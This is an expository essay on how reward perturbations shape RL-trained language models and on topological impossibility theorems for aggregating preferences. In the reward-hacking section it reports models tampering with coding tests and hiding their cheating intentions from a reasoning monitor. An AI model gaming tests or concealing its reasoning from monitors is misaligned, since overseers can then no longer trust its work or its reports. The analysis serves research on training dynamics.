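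Developers usually start from a model that already writes fluently, and many of them penalise it for moving away from that starting point. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. As GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain, the best policy then gives each answer y a probability proportional to

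(starting probability of y) · exp(R(y)/β).

This optimum is unique and varies continuously with the reward, so Xu's discontinuity results don't apply to it. Xu notes that an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, also restores continuity. With the KL penalty, exactly tied answers keep the odds they had in the starting model. A reward bonus of 0.001 for JSON multiplies its odds by exp(0.001/β). The table shows the resulting share of JSON answers for two starting models, which use JSON 50% and 1% of the time.

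| β | Odds multiplied by | JSON share, starting from 50% | JSON share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 50.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.001 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.0001 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that setting, a bonus of 0.001 has a moderate effect, but a bonus of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. The penalty replaces the jump with a slope, but the slope can be steep enough to look like a jump to anyone who changes rewards in steps of 0.1.

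To keep models using all their good answers, GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards so that every answer whose score reaches a threshold is equally likely. In the example, a threshold of 1 would give each format a 50% share with or without the bonus. But this creates a new jump at the threshold. If the starting model uses JSON 1% of the time and the reward for JSON falls from 1 to just below 1, the optimal share of JSON drops from 50% to about 1%.

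### Training stops before the optimum

Even without a penalty, training takes a finite number of steps and may end far from the optimum. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that a standard gradient method for choosing among a fixed set of actions converges to the best policy with certainty, but only as the number of steps goes to infinity. An earlier proof, in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), assumes that no two actions have the same average reward.

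Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give an equation for how the odds change during idealised training, in which the policy follows the exact gradient of expected reward. An outcome's advantage is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The logarithm of the odds between outcomes i and j grows at the rate

pᵢ · (advantage of i) − pⱼ · (advantage of j),

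where pᵢ and pⱼ are their current probabilities. For two formats whose rewards differ by Δ, this rate is 2p(1 − p)Δ, where p is the share of the better one. Starting from 50%, the better format reaches 99% after about 54/Δ units of training time. That is 54 units if the difference is 1, and 54,000 if it is 0.001. After the first 54 units, a bonus of 0.001 has raised the share of JSON only to 50.7%.

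At any fixed stopping time, the share in this idealised model varies continuously with the bonus. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) proves a similar result for a training method that combines several rewards with adjustable weights, showing that the policy is a continuous function of the weights after any finite number of updates.

Training can also break a tie without any change in reward. If the two formats tie and the model gives no other answers, both advantages are zero and the odds do not change. If the model also gives some wrong answers, both correct formats have the same positive advantage, but the more common one gets the larger update because the equation multiplies the advantage by the probability. Its lead grows, though more slowly as the wrong answers disappear. Sinha and colleagues point out that random initialisation or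 sampling noise determines which outcome gets the early lead.

In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, a policy trained with a standard algorithm ended up mostly in one region, despite an entropy bonus. Dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability made the policy cover all four and reduced its distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. Under this correction, outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards, so a reward bonus of 0.001 would give JSON a probability of 50.02%. The policy changes gradually with the reward but no longer maximises it.

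Random rewards are an extreme case because they make every policy equally good on average. Earlier work found that training some Qwen models on random rewards could still improve their mathematics. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues concluded that the choice of training algorithm affects such results.

### Small differences that training magnifies

Some training algorithms reintroduce the jump. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with two samples, this keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. One JSON answer and one plain answer therefore get advantages of +1 and −1, whether the bonus is 0.001 or 1. If the bonus becomes a deduction of 0.001,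 the advantages swap. If the rewards are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the normalised advantage is undefined. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) discusses this case for groups in which every answer is correct.

In larger groups, the effect of the bonus depends on the other answers. Suppose a group of eight has four wrong answers with reward 0, two correct plain answers with reward 1 and two correct JSON answers with reward 1.001. The standard deviation is about 0.5, and the correct answers get advantages of 0.999 and 1.001, so the bonus hardly matters. Once the model has learned the task, a group may have four plain and four JSON answers, all correct. The standard deviation is then 0.0005, and the advantages are −1 and +1, so the bonus has as much influence as correctness had before. The calculation in the table above no longer applies, because GRPO has magnified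 the bonus but not the KL penalty.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the division on a reward model that gives fine-grained but noisy scores. Removing the division raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the number of distinct answers on a test of variety from 2.08 to 2.28. The division made little difference in mathematics, where answers were either right or wrong.

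*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) found a similar problem in training models to recommend items. If only one recommendation list in a group contains an item that anyone wanted, that list gets the same advantage whether one or all of 40 people named the item. One training run with this scaling diverged after about 850 steps, but another that controlled list length trained normally. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes an alternative, Dr. GRPO, which omits the division.

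### Experiments with several reward models

Developers often train one model with several rewards. Xu represents this with an effective reward, a weighted average of the separate rewards whose weights may depend on the text so far. If the weights are fixed and no separate reward changes by more than ε, the effective reward changes by at most ε, so the same theorems apply. Averaging can also create new ties. Suppose helpfulness and safety have equal weight, answering a borderline question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and refusing scores the reverse. Both choices have an effective reward of 0.5, so a slight change to either reward model determines which one scores higher.

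Xu's own experiment used a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that handles text and images. Training covered safety, human values and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each. Xu compared three training runs:

- Model 1 was the baseline.
- Model 2 had the same data and the same mixture of prompts, but a slightly modified safety reward model.
- Model 3 had the same reward models as Model 1, but its training data left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

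Models 2 and 3 differed substantially from Model 1 on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training data. Xu calls the comparison with Model 2 strong evidence that a small change in reward can shift the final policy.

The evidence is weaker than that. Xu reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, so ordinary variation between runs, which Xu acknowledges is common, could explain some or all of the differences. The paper also doesn't say how much the modified reward model's scores changed, so readers can't compare that change with the difference between the policies. Even a reliable difference between two models could come from a steep but continuous change rather than a jump. To tell them apart, researchers would need to make the change in reward smaller and smaller, with several runs at each size, and see whether the difference between the policies shrinks too.

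A steep response is plausible because Xu normalised rewards within groups of eight answers and used a KL coefficient of only 0.001. The comparison with Model 3 matches the theory less closely, since it changed the training data but kept the same reward models.

Xu also discusses an experiment by Liang and colleagues (2025), who varied the mix of datasets used to train a multimodal model. Removing a single dataset caused large changes in performance on several tests. Xu treats this result as only suggestive, because removing a dataset may greatly change the effective reward.

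### Reinterpreting earlier findings

Much of the paper's other evidence is Xu's reinterpretation of earlier experiments. In one, OpenAI trained o3-mini models on coding tasks with a grader that only checked whether the tests passed. The models learned to tamper with the tests, and cheating attempts reached nearly 80%. When a stronger grader penalised tampering, the models didn't learn to cheat. The difference fits Xu's result about incomplete rewards, but a discontinuity isn't needed to explain it, since the two graders reward cheating very differently.

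In a follow-up, OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor read its written reasoning and spotted plans to cheat. The model cheated less, but when it did, it hid its intentions and the monitor almost never caught it. Xu reads this as an abrupt shift between two strategies, but concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown. The shift could also have been gradual, with hidden cheating replacing open cheating as the penalty took effect.

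For instruction-following, Xu relies on Fu and colleagues (2025), who compared four Qwen models before and after training that rewarded correct reasoning. Instruction-following dropped most in Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy on mathematics rose from 13.6% to 28.4% while the share of answers that satisfied all of the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. In the other three models, this share fell by less than two percentage points. These results show that a skill can decline when the reward doesn't measure it, but they provide little evidence about continuity because they compare models before and after training, not models trained on two similar rewards.

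Xu's example of a useful tie-breaker is a length penalty from Aggarwal and Welleck (2025). The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.0003 for each token by which the answer missed a requested length. The models learned to match the requested length while still reasoning well. But the penalty was much more than a tiny perturbation, since a model that missed the target by 1,000 tokens lost 0.3, almost a third of the reward for a correct answer.

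## Why preferences on a sphere cannot be combined continuously

A weighted average of rewards, like the one Xu uses to describe training with several reward models, needs scores on a common scale. In many group decisions there is no such scale, and people can only report which of two options they prefer. A rule must then combine the preferences themselves, and the shape of the space of preferences can make it impossible to do this both continuously and fairly.

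### A linear preference is a direction

Suppose a town must decide how much parkland and road to have. A person's preference is linear if an extra unit of each good is worth the same to them however much the town already has. Someone with a linear preference who values a hectare of park at 3 and a kilometre of road at 4 ranks a plan with x hectares of park and y kilometres of road by 3x + 4y. Plans with equal totals lie on a straight line, and the arrow (3, 4) points at right angles to that line, towards better plans.

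The arrow (6, 8) ranks all plans the same way as (3, 4), so only the direction matters. Dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), a point on the circle of radius 1. A person who dislikes roads has an arrow with a negative second coordinate. If people may like or dislike either good, their preferences fill the whole circle. With three goods they fill an ordinary sphere, and with m goods a sphere of dimension m − 1. This excludes complete indifference, whose arrow has length zero and so no direction.

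*Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences* (Chichilnisky, 1980) proved that no aggregation rule for two or more people on such a sphere is continuous, anonymous and unanimous. For two people with preferences p and q, anonymity means F(p, q) = F(q, p), and unanimity means F(p, p) = p. The mathematician Beno Eckmann had proved the same result in 1954 as a theorem about averages, without mentioning social choice. The theorem requires at least two goods. With one good there are only two preferences, "more" and "less", and a majority vote among an odd number of people meets all three conditions.

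People's preferences are rarely linear, since a tenth park is usually worth less than the first. But Chichilnisky (1982), in *Social Aggregation Rules and Continuity*, stresses that the conflict arises even when all preferences are linear, and allowing other preferences as well doesn't remove it. A smooth preference has an arrow at every plan, pointing in the direction that the person would most like to move from there. Given any rule that works for all smooth preferences, we can apply it only to linear ones and take the arrow of the collective preference at one fixed plan. As Lauwers explains, this gives a rule on the sphere. If the original rule were continuous, anonymous and unanimous, the new one would be too, but no such rule exists on the sphere. *Topological Complexity of Manifolds of Preferences* (1986) describes the obstacle geometrically. The space of all regular preferences, a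 broad class of smooth ones, has a sphere as a retract, which means that a continuous map carries the whole space onto the sphere and leaves every point of the sphere where it is.

### What goes wrong with angles

Averaging the angles of two preferences on the circle can give a direction nearly opposite to both. For example, 1° and 359° are only 2° apart, but their average is 180°.

Renumbering the angles moves the jump from 360° back to 0° but doesn't fix the averaging. With angles from −180° to 180°, the wishes 1° and −1° correctly average to 0°, but 179° and −179°, which are also two degrees apart, average to 0° when they should average to 180°. Taking the median instead of the mean doesn't help.

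Another idea is to bisect the shorter arc between the two wishes, which needs no numbering. This fails when the wishes are opposite, because neither arc is shorter. If the first person wants 0° and the second wants 179°, the result is 89.5°. If the second person's wish changes to 181°, the result jumps to 270.5°.

These failures happen because a full turn by one person moves the average by only half a turn. If the first person stays at 0° while the second turns from 0° to 360°, the average of the two angles goes from 0° to 180°. But the second person is then back at the start, so the result must be 0° again, and the rule has to jump by 180° somewhere.

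A rule can satisfy any two of the three conditions. Always returning north violates only unanimity, and averaging the angles violates only continuity. A rule that points along d·p + (2 − d)·q, where d is the distance between the tips of the arrows p and q, violates only anonymity.

The distance-weighted rule would fail if its two terms cancelled, since the sum would then have no direction. The terms cancel only if p and q are opposite and have equal weights. Equal weights require d = 1, but opposite arrows have d = 2, so the terms never cancel.

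### Counting turns

Proving that every possible rule fails takes more work. *Solving the social choice problem under equality constraints* (2017) calls this quite challenging even for the circle. The proof uses degree, the net number of times a continuous map wraps a circle or sphere around itself. Degree also settled the problems of square roots and of headings on a sphere.

Let F be a continuous rule for combining n people's preferences on the circle. If person k's preference moves once around the circle while everyone else's stays fixed, the result moves continuously and ends where it began, so it makes a whole number of net turns. This number, which may be zero or negative, is person k's degree, dₖ. It doesn't depend on where the other preferences are fixed, because moving them gradually could only change it gradually, which is impossible for a whole number.

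Next, let everyone start at 0° and turn once around the circle together. If F is unanimous, the result turns with them and makes exactly one turn.

If the people instead each make one full turn, one person at a time, the result makes d₁ turns while person 1 moves, d₂ while person 2 moves, and so on, for a total of d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

The relay and the joint turn must produce the same number of turns. To see why for two people, draw a square with the first person's angle along the bottom and the second person's up the side, both from 0° to 360°. The joint turn is the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The relay runs along the bottom edge and then up the right-hand edge. Pulling the relay's path in towards the diagonal gives a continuous family of paths between the same two corners. At both corners everyone is at 0°, so the result makes a whole number of turns along each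 path, and this number cannot change from one path to the next. The same argument works for n people. Therefore

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ = 1.

If F is also anonymous, everyone has the same degree d, so n·d = 1. No whole number d satisfies this for n ≥ 2, so F cannot exist. With two people, d would have to be 1/2, which corresponds to the half turn the average of the angles makes before it jumps.

Rules that treat people unequally can satisfy the equation. For three people with angles a, b and c, the rule a + b − c is continuous and unanimous, and its degrees are 1, 1 and −1. The distance-weighted rule has degrees 1 and 0. If p stays at 0° while q makes a full turn, the result is at 16.6° when q is at 20°, reaches 30° when q is at 60°, and is back at 0° when q is at 180°. During the rest of the turn, it moves out to the other side and back. The second person's degree is 0 because the result never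 goes all the way round the circle.

On a sphere of higher dimension, a person's preference sweeps over the whole sphere instead of making a turn, and the degree counts how often the result wraps around the sphere. Lauwers replaces the picture of the square with algebra. The list (1, 1, …, 1) represents everyone wrapping once together. It is the sum of the lists (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on, each of which represents one person wrapping alone. Under a continuous rule, the degree for a sum of such lists is the sum of their degrees, so the degrees for each person wrapping alone again add up to 1.

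The proof still works if we weaken unanimity to require only that, when everyone wants p, the result is never exactly opposite p. The result can then be moved continuously to p along the shorter arc. This deformation doesn't change the degree, so the joint turn still has degree 1. Chèze (2018) proves this step in *Topological Aggregation, the Twin Paradox and the No Show Paradox*. An anonymous continuous rule must therefore sometimes return the exact opposite of what everyone wants, so tolerating errors of up to 179° from a unanimous wish doesn't remove the impossibility.

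Chèze also proves an impossibility without assuming anonymity or unanimity. Suppose there are at least three people, and whenever one of them adopts another's preference, the result must move closer to that preference unless it is already there. If two people turn together while the rest stay still, the result can never be exactly opposite to their shared preference, so their degrees must add up to 1. Since this holds for every pair, d₁ + d₂ = d₁ + d₃ = d₂ + d₃ = 1, so each degree is 1/2, which is impossible because degrees are integers. A similar argument shows that no continuous rule can always move the result closer to the preference of a person who decides to vote.

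All these proofs need the whole sphere. Chèze notes that the argument fails if a single point is missing. For a large class of spaces, continuous, anonymous and unanimous rules exist for every number of people exactly when the space of preferences is contractible.

### Recording how strongly people prefer things

Perhaps a rule could do better if it took into account how strongly people prefer one option to another. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent this by assigning a number to each option, and a person compares lotteries by their average number. If B's number is halfway between those of A and C, the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and tossing a fair coin for A or C.

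The economist Paul Samuelson had conjectured that Arrow's impossibility theorem, an older result about combining rankings, would also hold for these utilities. *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (Schmeidler and Kalai, 1977) proved that it does if the rule must be continuous, but not otherwise. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences* (Chichilnisky, 1983 working paper, published 1985) showed that Chichilnisky's three conditions also conflict when the number of options is finite and at least three.

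The zero point and the unit of these utilities are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. Chichilnisky therefore rescales each person's numbers so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. With three options, the possible lists of numbers form a loop along six edges of a cube:

(1, 0, 0) → (1, 1, 0) → (0, 1, 0) → (0, 1, 1) → (0, 0, 1) → (1, 0, 1) → (1, 0, 0).

Along the first edge, for example, the second option rises from tied for worst to tied for best. The loop has corners, but topologically it is a circle. With m options, the lists form a sphere of dimension m − 2.

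A person who is indifferent between all the options has the list (0, 0, 0), a point separate from the loop. A continuous rule that respects unanimity cannot return this point as a compromise when nobody is completely indifferent. The profiles in which nobody is completely indifferent form a connected set, so a continuous rule must map them to a connected set of results. Unanimity puts the whole loop in that set, so the set cannot also contain the separate point. The result for these profiles must therefore stay on the loop, where the degree proof applies.

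Adding up people's utilities and rescaling the sum is discontinuous where their preferences cancel out. Suppose one person's list is (1, 0.5, 0) and another's is (0, 0.5, 1). The sum is (1, 1, 1), which is complete indifference. If the second person's middle number rises to 0.51, the sum becomes (1, 1.01, 1), which rescales to (0, 1, 0). If it falls to 0.49, the sum becomes (1, 0.99, 1), which rescales to (1, 0, 1). A change of 0.02 in one person's utility therefore turns the group's best option into its worst. The unscaled sums are nearly the same and show that the group is almost indifferent in both cases, but rescaling discards that information.

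Chichilnisky found that a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule exists when there are infinitely many options, because a sphere of infinite dimension is contractible. She considers this result fragile because her rule is a limit of rules for larger and larger finite sets of options, and none of those rules respects unanimity.

### Rules that deform into a dictatorship

Some inequality between people is unavoidable. To study how severe it must be, Chichilnisky (1982), in *The topological equivalence of the pareto condition and the existence of a dictator*, dropped anonymity and strengthened unanimity to the Pareto condition, which requires the group to prefer one option to another whenever everyone in it does. For two people whose preferences are points on the circle and are not opposite, the group's preference must then lie on the shorter arc between them.

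Two continuous functions are homotopic if one can change gradually into the other while staying continuous. For two people, every continuous Pareto rule is homotopic to a dictatorship, a rule that always returns the same person's preference.

1. Suppose person 1 wants to go north. If person 2 wants to go slightly east of south, the result must lie on the eastern side of the circle. If person 2 leans slightly west of south, it must lie on the western side. By continuity, when person 2 wants exactly south, the result must belong to both sides, so it is either north or south. One person gets exactly what they want.
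2. The same person must win for every pair of opposite wishes, because a change of winner would require a jump.
3. Suppose the winner is person 2. The result is then never exactly opposite to person 2's wish. Opposite wishes give person 2's own wish, and in all other cases the result lies on the shorter arc, which doesn't reach that far.
4. The result can therefore slide to person 2's wish by the shorter route. Doing this at every profile at once changes the rule gradually into person 2's dictatorship.

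With more people, a continuous Pareto rule gives one person degree 1 and everyone else degree 0. Lauwers shows that this person gets their way even when all the others want the exact opposite. Under any continuous Pareto rule, one member of a committee of ten can therefore overrule the other nine in that case.

Chichilnisky's proof that the rule is also homotopic to that person's dictatorship uses an extra assumption, the weak positive association condition. Under this condition, if the result at some profile is the exact opposite of what person k wants, and everyone else then adopts that opposite preference, the result cannot switch to what k wants. Koshevoy showed in 1997 that the assumption is unnecessary on the circle. For preferences over three goods, Baryshnikov constructed a continuous Pareto rule for four people that cannot change gradually into a dictatorship without violating the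 Pareto condition on the way, which he interprets as a possibility result.

### How much power a homotopic dictator has

A rule that is homotopic to a dictatorship need not give any one person much power. If preferences are points on a line, for example, the ordinary average gives everyone equal weight, yet it is homotopic to every person's dictatorship, because the weight on any one person can grow gradually until it reaches 100%. On a circle or sphere, a rule can be homotopic to only one person's dictatorship, but that person may still have little influence in most situations.

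*Informational geometry of social choice* (Saari, 1997) gives the example of a group choosing a picnic spot on the beach around a lake. One person picks a spot, and then another may move it a little, perhaps to get out of the sun. This rule is homotopic to the first person's dictatorship, but both people affect the result. Saari calls the first person a dominant voter rather than a dictator, and adds that another voter can have more say than the dominant one when the two nearly agree.

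Under the distance-weighted rule, the first person is the homotopic dictator and gets their wish when the two people's wishes are opposite. But when the first person wants 0° and the second wants 20°, the result is 16.6°, much closer to the second person's wish.

Saari also proves that on spheres of even dimension, such as the ordinary sphere of preferences over three goods, continuity alone forces all but at most one person to have degree 0. He calls such rules essentially nonparticipatory. That term is too strong if it refers to practical influence, because a person with degree 0 can still change the result a lot, as the second person does in the distance-weighted rule.

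The most pointed counterexample comes from Baigent, in *Harmless Homotopic Dictators*, who constructed a family of continuous Pareto rules for two people on the circle. Let δ be the angle from person 1's wish to person 2's, up to 180°. The result lies in the same direction from person 1's wish, at an angle of

180° · (δ/180°)ᵗ,

where t is a number of at least 1 that the designer chooses. Angles on the other side work in the same way, as a mirror image. With t = 1, person 2 is a dictator. For every larger t, person 2 is still the homotopic dictator, but the result moves towards person 1's wish. The table shows how far the result is from what person 1 wants.

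| Angle between the wishes | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 90° | 45° | 0.2° | 0.0° |
| 150° | 150° | 125° | 29.1° | 0.0° |
| 170° | 170° | 160.6° | 101.6° | 0.6° |
| 179° | 179° | 178.0° | 170.2° | 103.1° |
| 180° | 180° | 180° | 180° | 180° |

If the two wishes are independent and all directions are equally likely, they are at most 170° apart in about 94% of cases. With t = 100, person 1 gets almost exactly what they want in all of these cases. Baigent concludes that Chichilnisky's theorem, unlike Arrow's, doesn't show that desirable conditions lead to an undesirable concentration of power. He grants that a homotopic dictator can obtain any result by misreporting their preference, but argues that manipulation is better studied directly.

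The drawback of Baigent's rules is that the result changes quickly when the wishes are almost opposite, by about t degrees for each degree that person 2 turns. If a designer limits this rate to L, person 2 must keep some influence whenever the wishes are within 180/L degrees of being opposite. This range is 1.8 degrees on either side for L = 100 and 90 degrees for L = 2.

Under these rules, one person's move towards another can also make the other worse off. With t = 100, if person 1 wants 0° and person 2 wants 180°, the result is 180°. If person 1 then moves 10° towards person 2, the result changes to 10.6°, which is 169.4° away from what person 2 wants. Chèze reports that MacIntyre proved in 1998 that, for two people with preferences on a circle, a continuous rule must be a dictatorship in the ordinary sense if the result always stays on the shorter arc between their preferences and one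 person's move towards the other never makes the other worse off.

In the two-person proof above, one person, say person 2, wins whenever the two wishes are opposite. From there, person 1 can reach any other position by moving towards person 2's wish. None of these moves may take the result away from person 2's wish, so person 2 always decides.

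## Preference spaces that allow continuous aggregation

On a circle or sphere of preferences, a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule would have to wrap the result around the space a fractional number of times, which is impossible. Chichilnisky and Heal (1983) proved in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox* that, for a large class of preference spaces, rules with all three properties exist for every number of people exactly when the space is contractible, meaning that it has no holes and can be continuously shrunk to a point.

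The theorem assumes that the preference space is a path-connected parafinite CW complex. Path-connected means that a continuous path joins any two preferences. You build a CW complex in stages, starting with separate points, then attaching line segments by their ends, discs by their edges, solid balls by their surfaces, and so on. A circle, for example, is one point and one segment with both ends attached to it. A CW complex is parafinite if it has finitely many pieces of each dimension. Lauwers cites Heal and Baryshnikov for the view that CW complexes cover most if not all preference spaces that arise naturally in economics, but adds that Horvath found shortcomings in this class.

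Without such conditions the theorem can fail. For example, the rational numbers are not contractible, but averaging is a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule on them, because the average of several rational numbers is rational.

If a complex has several separate pieces, rules exist for every number of people exactly when each piece is contractible. For example, if the only preferences are "more" and "less", each piece is a single point, and majority vote with ties going to "more" works for any number of people.

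### Holes that every number divides

To see why a rule for every number of people forces the space to be contractible, suppose the space contains a loop g that cannot shrink to a point. We can add loops by travelling along one and then another, and we treat two loops as equal if one can deform continuously into the other. As on the circle, a joint trip by n people around g makes the result trace g, and a relay must have the same effect. Anonymity means that each person's trip in the relay contributes the same loop a, so

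g = n·a.

Every loop must therefore consist of n copies of some other loop. On a circle, each loop has a whole number that counts how many times it goes around. A loop that goes around once cannot be two copies of another loop, because 1 is not twice a whole number.

Some holes pass this test for certain values of n. Consider the orientations in space of a rod with identical ends. Rotating the rod end over end by half a turn gives a loop g that cannot shrink to a point, but following g twice gives a loop that can. Three copies of g therefore equal g, so g is divisible by 3. It is not divisible by 2, because two copies of any loop in this space can shrink to a point.

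Requiring a rule for every n excludes all such cases. In a parafinite complex, finitely many basic loops generate all the others. If there are only m different loops, m copies of any loop shrink to a point, so the only loop divisible by m is the one that shrinks. If there are infinitely many, at least one behaves like the loop that goes once around a circle, which is not divisible by every n. So every loop must shrink to a point. Lauwers repeats the argument with spheres in place of loops to exclude holes of higher dimensions. By a theorem of J. H. C. Whitehead, a path-connected CW complex without holes of any dimension is contractible.

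In *On the topological social choice model*, Weinberger (2004) proved that a connected complex with finitely many pieces is contractible if it has a rule for even one committee size n > 1. A committee of three therefore cannot combine orientations of the rod either. The space's loops pass the test for n = 3, but the space also has a two-dimensional hole. Integers count how many times a sphere wraps around that hole, and they fail the test because 1 is not divisible by 3.

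In a space built from infinitely many pieces, a loop around a hole can be divisible by every positive whole number. One example is an endless row of circles, each connected to the next by a tube so that going once around the first circle is equivalent to going twice around the second, once around the second is equivalent to three times around the third, and so on. For any n, each loop is then equivalent to n trips around some loop further along. Weinberger showed that some non-contractible infinite complexes have rules for every number of people, and characterised them.

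A similar argument applies to majority rule, even without anonymity. Suppose a continuous rule must return y whenever more than half the people want y. If one of three people travels around a loop while the other two stay together at its starting point, the result does not move. So the result stays fixed when the three take turns going around the loop, but it must trace the loop when they go together. *On the homotopy type of choice spaces* (Samaga, 2018) uses this to show that a space with such a rule for three or more people has no holes. It also proves that a contractible complex has a continuous majority rule if each point touches only finitely many pieces of the complex.

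Lauwers notes that Eckmann's 1954 paper on averages already contained the theorem for polyhedra. Eckmann returned to the subject in *Social choice and topology* (2004). *Topological Aggregation of Preferences* (1994) extends the theorem to a continuum of people and describes the resulting rules as generalised averages.

### Averaging and mapping back

The other half of the theorem comes with a recipe. If the preference space P is convex, the ordinary average is a rule. If P is contractible but not convex, put it in a larger space of lists of numbers and fill it in to make its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Because P is contractible, there is a retraction r of the hull onto P, a continuous map that leaves every point of P where it is. The rule is then

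F(p₁, …, pₙ) = r((p₁ + … + pₙ)/n).

This rule is continuous because averaging and r are both continuous, and it is anonymous because the average doesn't depend on the order of the preferences. If everyone wants p, the average is p, and r maps p to itself.

Suppose everyone in a town wants more parkland and more road, and disagrees only about the relative value of the two. Their linear preferences fill a quarter circle from (1, 0), which values only parkland, to (0, 1), which values only roads. If two people hold the first preference and one holds the second, the average is (0.67, 0.33). This lies inside the circle, so r moves it out to the circle by dividing it by its length, 0.745. The result is (0.89, 0.45), so the town values a hectare of parkland twice as much as a kilometre of road. This division is always possible on the quarter circle because the average is at least 0.71 from the centre,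 whereas on the full circle the average can be at the centre, where its length is zero.

The collective arrow in this example is at 26.6° to the parkland axis. Averaging the three angles would put it at 30°, and taking their median would put it at 0°. All three methods are continuous, anonymous and unanimous here, so the theorem allows any of them. The median also satisfies Arrow's independence condition, under which the group's ranking of two plans depends only on how individuals rank those two.

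The choice of retraction can favour one good over another. Suppose one person values only parkland, (1, 0), and another only roads, (0, 1), so the average is (0.5, 0.5). Dividing the average by its length gives (0.71, 0.71), which treats the goods alike. We could instead extend a line from (0, −1) through the average until it meets the quarter circle at (0.6, 0.8), which favours roads. This rule still treats the two people equally, since swapping their preferences doesn't change the result.

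### Ruling out one direction

A circle with one point missing is contractible, so a group can combine its members' preferred directions of travel if nobody wants to go exactly south. With north at 0°, each preferred direction has an angle strictly between −180° and 180°, and averaging these angles is a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule.

This rule is not very good because, as on the full circle, wishes of 179° and −179°, which both point almost due south, average to due north. The rule is continuous only because no wish can move between these angles through south. If people rule out a whole arc centred on south, the result becomes less sensitive to changes in a wish. The table shows the worst case for two people, in which one person's wish switches from one edge of the excluded arc to the other.

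| Width of excluded arc | Change in the wish | Change in the result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 2° | 179° | 89.5 |
| 10° | 10° | 175° | 17.5 |
| 90° | 90° | 135° | 1.5 |
| 180° | 180° | 90° | 0.5 |

If people exclude only south itself, the ratio has no upper limit, so the rule has no Lipschitz constant.

Even with a 90° arc excluded, the average can go against everyone's wishes. Two people who want 135° and −135° would both rather go south than north, but their average is north, which violates the Pareto condition. For the average to lie on the shorter arc between any two wishes, the excluded arc must cover at least half the circle.

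### Does contractibility mean agreement?

Heal interprets contractibility as "limited agreement". On the circle without south, people agree only on not going south. Chichilnisky and Heal write that contractibility generalises earlier conditions under which majority voting works well. One of these is single-peakedness, which requires that all options lie along a line and that each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite.

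Lauwers doubts that Heal's reading extends to every contractible space. For example, a spiral is contractible, but it is hard to say what people whose preferences lie on one agree about. The deformation that shrinks a space to a point may also be too wild to interpret. *Solving the social choice problem under equality constraints* gives the lack of an intuitive meaning as one possible reason the theorem has not become more popular.

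Contractibility is a poor measure of how much people disagree. Suppose the possible preferences over three goods are the directions exactly 1° away from some direction p. Any two of these preferences differ by at most 2°, but together they form a ring, so no continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule exists. The circle without south does have such a rule, even though it includes the opposite preferences east and west. Adding the preferences inside the 1° ring turns it into a disc, which is contractible. Allowing more varied preferences can therefore make aggregation possible, because the added preferences can serve as compromises.

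In some settings the absence of holes does amount to agreement. In *Intersecting Families of Sets and the Topology of Cones in Economics*, Chichilnisky assigns each trader in a market a convex cone of prices. She defines limited social diversity as the absence of holes in the union of any group's cones, and proves that this holds exactly when all the cones have a price in common. For instance, if three traders' cones overlap in pairs but share no price, their union surrounds a hole. The proof requires the cones to be convex, or at least to meet similar restrictions on how they overlap, so it doesn't justify Heal's reading for contractible spaces in general.

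*Solving the social choice problem under equality constraints* replaces contractibility with a test from optimisation. It considers people who each pick a favourite point from a bounded set defined by equations, such as the production plans that meet a firm's technical requirements. For almost all values of the constants in these equations, no rule exists. A rule can exist only if one constraint fixes some quantity at the maximum or minimum that the other constraints allow. For example, the feasible plans might form a sphere, with profit rising with height. If the firm's owner demands a profit between the minimum and maximum, the plans that meet the demand form a circle. If the owner demands the maximum profit, only the top of the sphere remains.

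The paper treats this as a case where an owner's rational behaviour also solves the group's problem. But a typical function reaches its maximum at a single point, which leaves the group nothing to decide.

### Recording strengths, and rewards from human raters

We can also remove the hole by letting preferences have different strengths. If an arrow's direction represents a person's preference and its length, from 0 to 1, represents the strength, the possible preferences form a disc. Without a maximum strength, they fill the whole plane. Both spaces are convex, so the ordinary average is a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule. Two equally strong opposite preferences average to the centre, which represents complete indifference.

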